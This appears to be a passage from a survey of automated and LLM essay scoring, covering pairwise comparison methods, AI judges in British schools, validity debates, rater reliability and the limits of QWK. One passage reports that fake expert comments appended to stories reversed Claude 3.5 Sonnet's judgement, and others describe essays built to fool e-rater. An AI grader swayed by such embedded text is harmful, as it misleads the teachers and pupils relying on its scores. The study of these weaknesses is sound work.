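Two essays with equal values each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and an essay whose value is 2 higher than the other's has an 88% chance. In the classic version, the Bradley–Terry model, an essay's value depends only on its wins and losses. Shibata and Miyamura instead trained a small neural network to calculate the value from a numerical representation of the text. They then converted the values to scores linearly, giving the essay with the lowest value the bottom score on the scale and the essay with the highest value the top score.

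The table compares this method with asking the same models directly for a score. The figures are QWK averaged over the eight prompts in each dataset.

| Model | ASAP, direct | ASAP, comparisons | TOEFL11, direct | TOEFL11, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.429 | 0.617 | 0.133 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.315 | 0.635 | 0.170 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.670 | 0.021 | 0.633 |
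| GPT-4o mini | 0.426 | 0.630 | 0.122 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 0.509 | 0.653 | 0.238 | 0.645 |

The gains are large for every model, and the method needs no essays scored by people. But the method both replaces scores with comparisons and stretches the results over the whole scale, so the gains combine the effects of the two changes. Shibata and Miyamura also tested a method by Lee and colleagues that rescales the scores without comparing essays. With GPT-4o, it reached 0.532 on TOEFL11, which suggests that much of the improvement there came from better use of the scale. On ASAP it reached only 0.491, slightly below direct scoring, so the ASAP result is better evidence that comparisons improve the ranking itself.

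Llama 3.1 8B was the worst of the five models at direct scoring on both datasets, but with pairwise comparisons it beat GPT-4o on ASAP. This may be partly due to the neural network, which used text representations from a separate OpenAI model. In trials with GPT-4o's decisions, the network gave good results with as few as 50 or 100 pairs, even though many of the essays cannot have appeared in any comparison. It did better than the Bradley–Terry model, which ignores the text, at every number of pairs tested.

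Reversing the order of the essays in a pair changed 10% of GPT-4o's decisions on ASAP and 17% on TOEFL11. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 43% and 51%. Asking about each pair in both orders cancels most of this effect, but it doubles the number of requests, from 5,000 to 10,000 for 5,000 pairs. The correction changed QWK by less than 0.03 for every model.

A harder problem is that comparisons alone cannot show how good the best essay is. Shibata and Miyamura acknowledge that their method gives it the top score regardless. Only 10 of the 1,000 essays that Rangel and Davalos sampled had earned a 6, the top score. At that rate, about three in four classes of 30 pupils would have no essay worth a 6, but the method would still give a 6 to the best essay in every class.

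Comparing new essays with ones that people have already scored avoids this problem. In *Rank-Then-Score*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one LLM to compare each new essay with a few of these scored essays. If the new essay beats the stronger ones, only scores near the top of the scale remain as candidates. A second fine-tuned model then reads the essay and the candidate scores and gives the final score. *Pair2Score* (2026) describes a related approach, in which researchers first train a model to compare essays and then turn it into one that scores them.

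In Cai and colleagues' study, the comparisons improved agreement with human scores only slightly. On ASAP, average QWK rose from 0.781 to 0.798 with one model and from 0.783 to 0.794 with another. On essays from a Chinese-language examination, it rose from 0.746 to 0.765. Small gains make sense if comparisons mainly correct how a model uses the score scale, because fine-tuning on human scores had already largely done that. A smaller trained system that compares each essay with up to 50 references still did better on ASAP, at 0.817.

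Results from other kinds of writing are mixed. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that models judging pairs of answers show position and length bias. On US law exams, a model that compared answers using the rubric did no better than one that used the rubric to score each answer directly.

### AI judges in schools

No More Marking, a British company that sells comparative judgement to schools, has used LLM comparisons on a far larger scale. The figures that follow are its own, and it has an interest in good results.

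No More Marking first asked LLMs to mark single pieces of writing against a rubric. According to its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, the results were "underwhelming", with some large errors that the company could not explain. Its early trials of asking LLMs to compare pieces also went badly. In January 2025, its *Superintelligent judges* reported a trial in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given the same 398 decisions that teachers had made about 48 stories by ten-year-olds. Reversing the order of the stories changed 23% of the model's decisions. In one pair, the company reversed the model's choice by adding fake expert comments to the ends of the stories. It concluded that LLMs could not work without human supervision.

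Later in 2025 No More Marking nevertheless added AI judges to its assessments, and by February 2026 it had used them on nearly half a million pieces of writing, according to its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026). The company recommends that AI make 90% of the decisions and teachers make the other 10%, which is enough for a teacher to see every piece twice. But schools choose the proportion, and Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* mentions two teachers who let AI make all the decisions, which removes the human check.

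No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* gives the most detailed results. It covers an assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils in Years 7 to 9 at 177 British schools. The AI judges agreed with 83% of the teachers' 133,983 decisions, while two human judges typically agree about 85% of the time.

A rough conversion helps to compare these figures with the correlations in other studies. If two judges' opinions of quality have a correlation of ρ and follow a normal distribution, they agree on a randomly chosen pair with a probability of

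$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

On this basis, 83% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.86, and 85% to 0.89. Both are far above the 0.50 to 0.60 that Ellis Page gave for two judges who score essays separately. If the pairs mixed the three year groups, these correlations make the method look better than it is, because a Year 9 piece is often easy to tell from a Year 7 one. But mixing would help human and AI judges alike, so the similar percentages are still good evidence that the AI judges order writing much as teachers do.

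The company adds that most disagreements were small. Half were between pieces no more than 15 points apart, on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most schools let AI make 90% of the decisions behind that scale, so the measured gap between two pieces largely reflects the AI's own judgements. The company also reports that all the very large disagreements were human errors, often caused by poor handwriting, but its own staff decided who was right.

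Comparing essays instead of scoring them directly may not completely remove the compression of scores. In a Year 3 assessment, nearly half of the schools chose AI judges and the rest used only teachers. No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports that both groups averaged 493, but the standard deviation was 39 with AI judges and 46 without. The ratio of 0.85 is much closer to 1 than the 0.62 that Rangel and Davalos found for direct scores. The company is unsure why the spread was narrower with AI judges, and because schools chose their own group, the pupils in the two groups may have differed.

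In *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), Christodoulou and Wheadon wrote that they still had to test whether pupils could trick the AI judges. Christodoulou, the company's director of education, had found no systematic way to do it. They also warned that if AI judges rewarded long-windedness, teachers would eventually teach it. Padding is therefore a risk with AI judges as well as with calibration that uses word counts.

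No More Marking's newest product, described in *Solving GCSE mocks with Comparative Judgement* (2026), combines comparisons with calibration. AI judges first rank each school's answers to each question, then compare a 20% sample from every school to put all the schools on one scale. At this stage the best answer gets full marks even if it doesn't deserve them. Teachers therefore mark a sample with the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the AI marks, and the company adjusts the AI marks to fit the teachers' marks. Each teacher typically marks the equivalent of six or seven scripts, and a senior teacher can overrule any AI mark.

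Fourteen schools tried the system in summer 2026 on practice papers for the GCSE, the national exam that pupils in England take at about 16. The company called the pilots very successful but gave no agreement figures. *Using AI in marking* (2026), from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, rules out AI as the sole means of awarding marks in the real exam.

It is also unclear whether GCSE answers need comparisons. Fox, Samra and Jung (*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, 2026) tested off-the-shelf models on 32,534 practice answers in five subjects, each marked by two examiners. The best models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other, and the models also did well on English essays.

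## The view that agreement with human raters is the wrong test

A model that agrees with examiners as closely as they agree with each other may still arrive at its scores in a different way. Some researchers therefore think agreement is the wrong test, or only a small part of the right one. They want to know whether the scores are valid, meaning that the scores measure what the testers intend. Specialists call what the testers intend to measure the construct, which for an essay test is some version of writing ability.

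If one rater judges an essay's argument and another counts its words, their scores may still agree closely, because students who argue well may also write more. The raters will differ on a short, sharp essay or a long, empty one, but if the sample contains few of these, the disagreement will barely lower QWK. Once students learn that the second rater counts words, long, empty essays will become more common.

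Ben-Simon and Bennett argued in 2007 that how a computer produces its scores matters even if they are comparable to human ones, partly because the features that best predict one group's scores may make little sense to writing teachers in general.

Many specialists now follow the psychometrician Michael Kane, who treats validity as an argument with several steps. The first step goes from the essay to a score, the second from that score to how the student would do on similar tasks with other raters, and the third to how the student writes outside the test. Agreement with human raters on one batch of essays mainly supports the first step. *Evaluating the role of AI in writing assessment development* (2026) uses Kane's framework to discuss what evidence AI scoring needs. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) examined automated scores across task types and test dates in *An exploratory study of the construct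 measured by automated writing scores*.

A dataset can also measure something other than what its name suggests. Perelman points out that the rubrics for sets 3 to 6 of ASAP score only understanding of a text, and that the materials for sets 5 and 6 describe them as reading tests. One question is about the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes list the acceptable answers. Perelman thinks a program that counted key phrases could score these responses very well. In the tests by Mansour and colleagues, GPT-3.5 agreed best with human raters on sets 5 and 6, so even its best results are little evidence of whether it can judge writing.

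### Essays written to fool a scoring program

The essay that repeated its paragraphs 37 times came from an experiment that Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002) described in *Stumping E-Rater*. They recruited 27 people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists, and told them how e-rater worked. They asked each writer for two essays on each of two GRE questions, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. E-rater and two trained raters then scored the 63 essays submitted.

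The two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but e-rater's correlations with them were only 0.42 and 0.37. In *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010) studied ordinary GRE essays and found that, on one type of question, a later version of e-rater had a correlation of 0.79 with a human rater, compared with 0.74 between two humans. Changes to the program may explain part of the improvement, but the contrast also suggests that good agreement on ordinary essays depends on students not writing for the machine.

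Writers found it easier to raise e-rater's score than to lower it. Powers and colleagues report that e-rater scored 26 of 30 essays higher than human raters did when the writers had predicted it would, but scored only 10 of 24 lower when they had predicted that. The gap was two points or more on the six-point scale for 8 of the 26 essays and a point and a half or less for the rest, so most tricks had a modest effect, even though the writers knew far more about e-rater than a typical student would. Powers and colleagues add that later versions flagged repetitive essays and sent them to human raters.

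Les Perelman, who directed writing programmes at MIT, considers such repairs irrelevant. In 2014 he and three students built BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into a long nonsense essay. One sentence it produced begins "Society will always authenticate curriculum". Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that he submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

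ETS researchers later built a detector for BABEL essays. Perelman objects that no student could use BABEL in an exam, whereas coaching companies can teach students to pad their essays and memorise rare words. The same objection applies to his own experiment, which shows that e-rater could give nonsense a high score but does not show how much an ordinary student could gain.

An LLM is less likely to give such text a high score, because it does not score by adding up a few counted features. But it may have weaknesses that e-rater lacked. In No More Marking's early trial, adding fake expert comments to the end of the stories reversed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice in one pair.

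### Length and the skills that programs leave out

Attali and Burstein, who developed e-rater's second version, conceded that a program that considered only length could agree with human raters almost as well as another human. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," Attali and Burstein wrote. In a 2012 chapter, *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman argued that length predicts scores mainly because the tests are so short. He gathered results from College Board reports, another researcher's study and his own assessments at MIT. He expressed them as shared variance, which is the square of the correlation:

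| Writing conditions | Variance shared by length and score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| One hour | about 20% | about 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |
| Untimed psychology essays, up to 1,250 words | 1.7% | 0.13 |

These figures come from different students, tasks and raters, so they differ in more than time. Word limits also make essays more similar in length, which by itself lowers the correlation. A strong correlation does not prove that raters reward length itself, since a student with more to say in 25 minutes will write more. Still, the table is a good reason not to assume that a program that does well on short timed essays will do well on coursework.

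Deane (2013), in *On the Relation Between Automated Essay Scoring and Modern Views of the Writing Construct*, partly defended e-rater. As Perelman summarises it, Deane argued that e-rater measures vocabulary, accuracy and fluency, and that writers who have mastered these can attend more to argument and audience. On this account, e-rater measures skills that support good argument, but not argument itself. Perelman replies that much of the evidence on fluency comes from schoolchildren who wrote for 12 or 15 minutes, and that keyboards and spellcheckers have changed how people write. Deane and Quinlan (2010), in *What automated analyses of corpora can tell us about students' writing skills*, suggested that researchers study the process of writing as well as the finished essay.

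Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani found that adding measures of topic vocabulary to e-rater hardly changed its agreement with human raters, and inferred that the raters had paid little attention to content. But those measures only compared an essay's words with the words in high- and low-scoring essays, which is a crude test of content. Raters may have cared a great deal about content while e-rater predicted their scores from features that tend to accompany good content, and high agreement cannot show which explanation is right.

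### Language and content in German stories

LLMs process the whole text, so in principle they can respond to the qualities that e-rater missed. Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI grade your essays?*, tested this on 20 stories by German pupils in Years 7 and 8. Thirty-seven teachers each rated three stories on ten criteria, using a six-point scale. Each story got three to seven ratings, which the researchers averaged. Five models from 2024 or earlier rated every story ten times without scored examples.

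OpenAI's o1-preview came closest to the teachers, with a rank correlation of 0.74 on overall quality. The version of GPT-4o that the paper calls GPT-4 reached 0.58, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.42. Two open models did poorly, with 0.31 for Mixtral and 0.09 for Llama 3. Their scores for the same story varied so much from run to run that the ICC was about zero. Llama 3 did much better on English essays in the study by Mathew and colleagues, so the German result may reflect the language or the set-up more than the model's general ability.

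For five of the criteria, the table shows how closely the models agreed with the teachers and how closely each rater's score on the criterion followed that rater's overall score.

| Criterion | GPT-4o and teachers | o1 and teachers | Teachers: criterion and overall | GPT-4o: criterion and overall | o1: criterion and overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
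| Expression and sentences | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Plot logic | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Main part | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Introduction | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

The correlation between o1's scores and the teachers' averaged 0.76 on the four language criteria and 0.52 on the five content criteria. Teachers' overall scores followed plot logic most closely and spelling least, but for o1, spelling was among the criteria closest to the overall score. So o1 apparently gave spelling more weight than the teachers did, even though it ranked the stories much as they did. Critics of agreement as a test worry about this possibility.

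The evidence for this is only suggestive. With 20 stories, the 95% interval for o1's overall correlation runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.89, and the intervals for the two spelling figures, 0.61 and 0.89, overlap. A criterion can also correlate with the overall score without influencing it, because good spellers may also write better stories. And if teachers agree less about introductions than about spelling, no model could match them as well on introductions. However, the results fit what Mathew and colleagues found in English, where models took marks off strong essays for small errors. O1 also gave higher average scores than the teachers for plot logic (5.2 against 3.9) and lower ones for spelling.

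### Whether trait scores add anything to an overall score

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) show in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* that separate scores for logic, grammar and vocabulary may reveal very little about a model's judgement, although they seem to reveal more than one overall score does. They used 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English, which 80 raters had scored for overall quality and on ten traits. The raters agreed poorly with one another, so the researchers kept only the 12 who had scored consistently on everything and combined their scores, adjusting for how severe each rater was.

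On these combined scores, overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with each of the three traits the researchers report in detail. A model could therefore appear to judge logic very well without considering it separately. When they asked GPT-4.1 about logic, its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the human logic scores. When they asked it only about overall quality, the correlation with those same logic scores rose to 0.92. For willingness to communicate, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.91. Human raters showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

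Bannò and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could find the strengths and weaknesses within each essay:

1. Put all ten traits on a common scale, by subtracting each trait's average across essays and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Average the ten results to get the essay's general level.
3. Subtract each trait's result from that level. A large positive difference marks a relative weakness, and a large negative one marks a relative strength. The threshold is one standard deviation of these differences across essays.
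4. Do the same with the model's scores, and check whether it picks out the same strengths and weaknesses.

An essay can thus be weak in logic for its writer even if it is more logical than most essays. The researchers measured success with F<sub>0.5</sub>, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises false alarms more than missed cases. Guessing would score about 12.

| Rater | Finding weaknesses | Finding strengths |
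|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| One human rater per essay | 31.4 | 34.6 |

All three models did better than guessing, so their trait scores contain some information beyond overall quality. They did about as well as one human rater, but two human raters together beat every model on average. Bannò and colleagues conclude that LLMs tend to be better at finding weaknesses and humans at finding strengths, but the averages differ by only a few points, and Llama did slightly better than the single rater on strengths.

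None of these results is high, and the reference scores may be part of the reason. If a trait correlates at 0.98 with overall quality, the two typically differ by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so some of the supposed strengths and weaknesses may be noise. The human rater also had a small advantage because the reference included that rater's own scores.

### The evidence ETS asks for

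ETS has long required more than agreement from e-rater. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, list these checks:

- The features that the program measures should fit the rubric and the purpose of the test.
- Its correlation and QWK with human scores should be at least 0.70.
- Neither figure should be more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
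- Its average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.
- Its scores should relate to outside measures, such as other test sections and English grades, much as human scores do.
- It should treat groups of test takers alike, with a stricter limit of 0.10 standard deviations.
- The programme should simulate how the change would affect the scores it reports.

Only the second, third and fourth checks rely entirely on matching human scores for test takers overall, and a system could pass all three but fail the first.

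In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to LLMs. They compare the evidence needed for human raters, feature-based programs and generative AI. Generative AI is attractive because developers don't have to design features by hand, but Casabianca and colleagues argue that it needs more extensive evidence because it is less transparent and may be inconsistent.

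Perelman could criticise e-rater's measure of organisation, the first item on ETS's list, because ETS had published it. The program counted units such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion, and gave no credit for more than three main points. A teacher can judge whether that is a sensible definition of organisation. An LLM is less transparent because it has no comparable list of features and weights, so testers must infer what affects its scores from how it responds to different essays. They must also have the model score the same essays repeatedly to check consistency, and redo these tests if the provider changes the model.

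### A model's reasons as evidence

An LLM can also write a rationale for its score, but the rationale may not supply the missing list of features. A rationale written after the score cannot have influenced it. If the model writes its reasons first, they can affect the score, because the model generates each word from all the preceding text. But that text also includes the essay and the instructions, which may affect the score in ways the reasons leave out.

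In Hardy's small experiment on race, ChatGPT's feedback changed along with its score. A teacher who saw only one score and its feedback would have had a plausible explanation for that score, whether or not that explanation was correct.

A set of trait scores can mislead in a similar way. In the German study, all nine of GPT-3.5's trait scores correlated at 0.86 or higher with its overall score. Seßler and colleagues suspect that the model relied more on the scores it had already written than on the story. If so, the ten scores were closer to a single judgement than to ten separate ones. This cannot fully explain why trait scores overlap, since Bannò and colleagues found overlap even though they asked about each trait in a separate prompt.

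Rationales can still suggest what to test, although experiments are better evidence of what affects a score than the model's own account. In the study by Mathew and colleagues, models often mentioned spelling mistakes in essays they had marked down. A researcher could correct the spelling in those essays, change nothing else and have the model score both versions several times. If the scores rose, spelling had affected them. Weakening the argument while keeping the length and grammar the same would test whether the model responds to content.

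### Human raters and the need for agreement

Defenders of agreement reply that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Handwriting, spelling and length influence human raters, sometimes even when the rubric doesn't call for it. ETS acknowledges that little is known about how raters think, especially during live scoring. A human rater's explanation of a score may therefore be incomplete, as a machine's may be.

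LLMs may even be closer than human raters to what Perelman wants in how they treat length. Rangel and Davalos found that the models' scores followed essay length far less closely than the human scores did. Some of the models' disagreement with people could therefore be a virtue. But the longer essays may have been better developed, in which case the models failed to give credit for that development. The scores alone are not enough to tell which is true.

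This reply does not show that agreement with human raters is sufficient, but there is a good case that it is necessary. If two human raters' scores correlate at 0.72, a rater who perfectly measured what the two have in common would correlate at about 0.85 with each of them. GPT-5 mini's agreement with human raters was 0.34 on the ASAP task where Mathew and colleagues found human agreement of 0.72, so it was either measuring something else or measuring the same thing badly.

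A defender of the model could still claim that it measures writing better than the raters do, since they may share a bias towards length. Supporting that claim would require evidence from outside the essay scores, such as grades or other writing by the same students. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani found that e-rater's scores were related to test takers' results on other parts of the GRE and TOEFL about as closely as human scores were.

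## How much agreement is enough, and how reliable human scores are

If agreement with human raters is necessary but not sufficient, a testing programme has to decide how much to require. Most programmes and researchers use thresholds that ETS researchers published in 2012, long before anyone scored essays with LLMs.

### The 2012 criteria

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) sets out three thresholds that also appear in ETS's checks on e-rater. The QWK between automated and human scores should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters. The average automated score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

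The 0.70 threshold is a rule of thumb. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that at 0.70, automated scores account for roughly half of the variance in the human scores, because 0.70 squared is 0.49. Half is a convenient round number, but this reasoning doesn't show that scores become accurate enough for a particular decision at that point.

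A model can reach a QWK of 0.70 and still give most essays a different score from the human one. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* used a sample of 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays. Human raters gave 79 of them a 1, 267 a 2, 372 a 3, 210 a 4, 62 a 5 and 10 a 6, so the scores have a variance of 1.13. If a model's scores have the same average and variance as the human scores, its QWK is 0.70 when the mean squared difference between the two sets is 0.3 × 2 × 1.13, or 0.68. That happens when 68% of the essays get a different score if every disagreement is by one point, or 17% if every disagreement is by two.

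The third threshold checks only severity, so a model such as Kimi-K2.6 can meet it easily and still compress its scores.

Williamson et al. wrote their guidelines for automated scores that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, and they treated agreement as only one of five kinds of evidence. A developer who cites 0.70 as a reason to remove the human raters is applying the guidelines well beyond their purpose.

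### How closely human raters agree

The second threshold depends on how well two people agree, which varies widely. The figures below for ASAP 2.0 come from Ormerod and Kehat. Those for ASAP and ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, come from Uto's *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026). Those for a state test come from *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, by Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026). Corsi and colleagues cite the two university figures, which date from the 1990s, as a benchmark for their own study.

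| Writing | Index | Agreement between two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by pupils in grades 6 to 8, state interim test | QWK | 0.94–0.96 |
| ASAP, eight tasks | QWK | 0.63–0.85 |
| ASAP 2.0 | QWK | 0.745 |
| ELLIPSE, six traits | QWK | 0.47–0.52 |
| UK psychology degrees, compulsory units | correlation | 0.47–0.93 |
| University examination answers | correlation | 0.47–0.72 |

For optional psychology units, the correlations were lower still, and some were not statistically significant.

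A standard of 0.70 is too low when human raters agree very closely. Xiong and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, score 500 of the stories from each grade. With their best prompt, its QWK was 0.81 in grade 6, 0.85 in grade 7 and 0.89 in grade 8, all well above 0.70. But the human raters' QWK in grade 6 was 0.96, so the model fell short by 0.15 and failed the second threshold there, though it passed in the other two grades.

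A QWK threshold of 0.70 may be too high when human raters agree poorly. Uto trained a BERT system on ELLIPSE whose average QWK was 0.54, which is below the threshold but higher than the 0.50 that two trained human raters averaged with each other.

A wide range of agreement between human markers also makes a weak benchmark. Corsi and colleagues had only one moderated mark for each assignment, so they compared their models with the published range of agreement between markers of similar work, 0.47 to 0.93. Their strongest model had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the marks at Cambridge, which is within that range, but so is almost any moderate correlation. Judging whether 0.67 is good for Cambridge would require a second mark for the same assignments.

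### What a perfect rater would achieve

Low agreement between human raters also limits how well any model can agree with them. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error, treats a rater's score as a true score plus a random error:

$$X = T + e$$

The true score T is the average that an essay would get if every qualified rater scored it. The errors average zero and are unrelated to T and to each other. If two raters have equally large errors, the correlation between them is the share of the variance that comes from true scores:

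$$\rho = \frac{\text{var}(T)}{\text{var}(T) + \text{var}(e)}$$

Now suppose that two raters correlate at 0.60 and that each one's scores have a variance of 1. The true scores then have a variance of 0.60 and the errors a variance of 0.40. A perfect rater would give every essay its true score. The covariance between those scores and one human rater's is 0.60, since the errors contribute nothing to it. Four results follow:

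- The perfect rater's correlation with one human rater is 0.60 / √0.60, or 0.77.
- Averaging two human raters halves the error variance to 0.20, so the average has a variance of 0.80. The perfect rater's correlation with it is 0.60 / √(0.60 × 0.80), or 0.87.
- The perfect rater's scores have a standard deviation of √0.60, so they spread only 0.77 times as widely as one human rater's.
- The slope of the perfect rater's scores on one human rater's is 0.60. If the human gives one essay a score 2 points higher than another's, the true scores differ by 1.2 points on average.

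The same calculation for other levels of human agreement gives these values:

| Correlation between two raters (also the slope) | Perfect rater and one human (also the relative spread) | Perfect rater and the average of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.745 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If two raters correlate at less than 0.49, even a perfect rater could not reach a correlation of 0.70 with one of them. Any model compared with a single rater on such essays will therefore fall short of that threshold.

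Uto used this reasoning to estimate two limits for public datasets. One is the QWK that a perfect rater would have with the average of two human raters, after matching its scores to their mean and spread. The other is the QWK that one more human rater would have with that average. In a simulation with very noisy raters, whose QWK with each other was 0.68, the formula estimated the perfect rater's limit at 0.90, and the actual limit was 0.89. The table gives average QWK across the ASAP tasks and the ELLIPSE traits.

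| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| One more human rater with the average of two | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| A perfect rater with the average of two | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Uto's BERT system | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| A stronger published system | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The table shows that the real ceiling is well above the agreement between two humans, which researchers often treat as the limit. On ASAP, BERT matched the human figure of 0.754 but fell short of what another human rater would reach against the same average. The stronger systems passed both levels, but the comparison is approximate because their developers used slightly different target scores or divided the essays differently.

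The perfect rater's score is the average on which the raters converge, so it includes any bias they all share. If they all favour long essays, a system that learns that preference will agree with them better. Uto points out that averaging two raters removes their separate errors but not the errors they share, so an ideal model without the shared bias could not reach the calculated ceiling.

### How much score compression is real

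A perfect rater's scores would spread less widely than one human's, so some of the compression that researchers report in LLM scores would appear even in a perfect rater's. On ASAP 2.0, where agreement between two humans is 0.745, a perfect rater's scores would spread 0.86 times as widely as the official scores if each official score came from one person, and 0.92 times if each was the average of two people's scores. The median model in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* had a ratio of 0.62, so most of its compression would not appear in a perfect rater's scores.

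The scores at the two ends of the scale support this. Assuming a straight-line relation, a perfect rater would average between 5.2 and 5.6 on essays with an official score of 6, while the models averaged 4.00. On essays with an official score of 1, a perfect rater would average between 1.3 and 1.5, while the models averaged 2.15. Noise in the human scores therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of each gap between the official score and the models' average, and the models account for the rest.

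In Kay and colleagues' study of bioscience essays, the slope of the model's marks on the human marks was only about 0.03. Noise in the human marks alone would lower the slope only to the correlation between human markers, and even the lowest such correlation for compulsory psychology units is 0.47.

The clearest evidence comes from the stories that Xiong and colleagues used. Their human raters agreed so closely that noise should reduce the spread of a perfect rater's scores by only about 3%. Yet gpt-oss-120b gave too many 2s on the 0-to-4 scale with all six prompts. With the worst prompt, it gave a 2 to about 59% of the stories, while the human raters gave a 2 to 20%. Unreliable human scores cannot explain this result, although the study covers only one fairly weak model.

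### Agreement within one point

On real essays, a constant score can have even higher adjacent agreement than the 75% of Rater C, who gave all eight essays in the earlier example a 4. A program that gave all 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays a 3 would be within one point of the human score on 849 of them (267 + 372 + 210), or 84.9%, and would match it exactly on 37.2%. The 18 open-weight models in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* were within one point on 82% to 95% of the essays, so the lowest of them did worse than the constant score. GLM-5.2 reached 94%, which seems a small improvement on 85%, although its QWK was 0.604.

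Companies nevertheless advertise this index. In November 2026 CoGrader, which sells an AI essay grader to teachers, announced that its grader for the Texas state tests came within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 responses. The press release in EdTech Chronicle, *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), gives 99.7% for short answers and 96.0% for essays, which implies that about three-fifths of the responses were short answers. Texas scores an essay's conventions from 0 to 2, so a program that gave every essay a 1 for conventions would always be within one point. The release gives neither the score distribution nor a QWK.

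The company's founder defended the one-point margin as the state's own standard for two human raters, but Texas uses that margin to decide when an expert has to read an essay. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* evaluated the state's own scoring engine using exact agreement, QWK and the standardised mean difference.

CoGrader's exact agreement of 80.4% is more informative because the company also gives a figure for two Texas raters, 63% to 75%. But the company took its test responses from the state's published scoring guides and rater-training materials, and the grader also uses the scoring guides for calibration. The release does not explain how the company kept the two uses separate. Responses in such guides tend to be clear examples of a score level, which makes them easier to score than ordinary student work. If the human figures come from live scoring, the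 comparison favours the grader.

### Faults of quadratic weighted kappa

QWK gives no credit for a constant score, but the same rate of agreement can produce different QWK values. *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems* (Yannakoudakis and Cummins, 2015) gives the example of a program that passes or fails 100 essays and agrees with the human verdict on 80. With only two possible scores, QWK is the same as ordinary kappa. In the example, kappa is 0.60 if human raters passed 50 of the essays and 0.49 if they passed 80. Comparing QWK between datasets is therefore risky even when the scale is the same.

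Yannakoudakis and Cummins's second example, which they regard as a paradox, is less convincing. Human raters again pass 80 of 100 essays. One program agrees with them on 40 essays and has a kappa of 0.12, while another agrees on 65 and has a kappa of zero. Kappa ranks the two programs correctly. The second passes 60 of the 80 essays the humans passed and 15 of the 20 they failed, which is 75% of each, so its verdicts are unrelated to theirs. The first is far too severe, passing only 20 essays, but the humans passed all 20 of them.

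Yannakoudakis and Cummins recommend replacing kappa with the statistician Kilem Gwet's AC coefficient, which assumes that raters agree by chance less often than kappa does. The program whose verdicts are unrelated to quality gets an AC of 0.46, and the severe one gets −0.20. With quadratic weights, giving every essay in the ASAP 2.0 sample a 3 yields about 0.92. AC is steadier than kappa when scores are lopsided, but a program can raise its AC by favoring the most common score.

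QWK also depends on how a programme combines its human ratings. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, trained scoring systems on ASAP using either the sum or the average of the same two ratings. On task 1, one system had a QWK of 0.66 with averages and 0.74 with sums, so it passed a 0.70 threshold only with sums. Rounding is the likely cause, since doubling every score on both sides leaves QWK unchanged. A 3 and a 4 add up to 7, but their average must be rounded to 3 or 4, which discards information. For another of their systems, unweighted kappa on the same task fell from 0.53 with averages to 0.35 with sums, because exact matches are harder on a longer scale.

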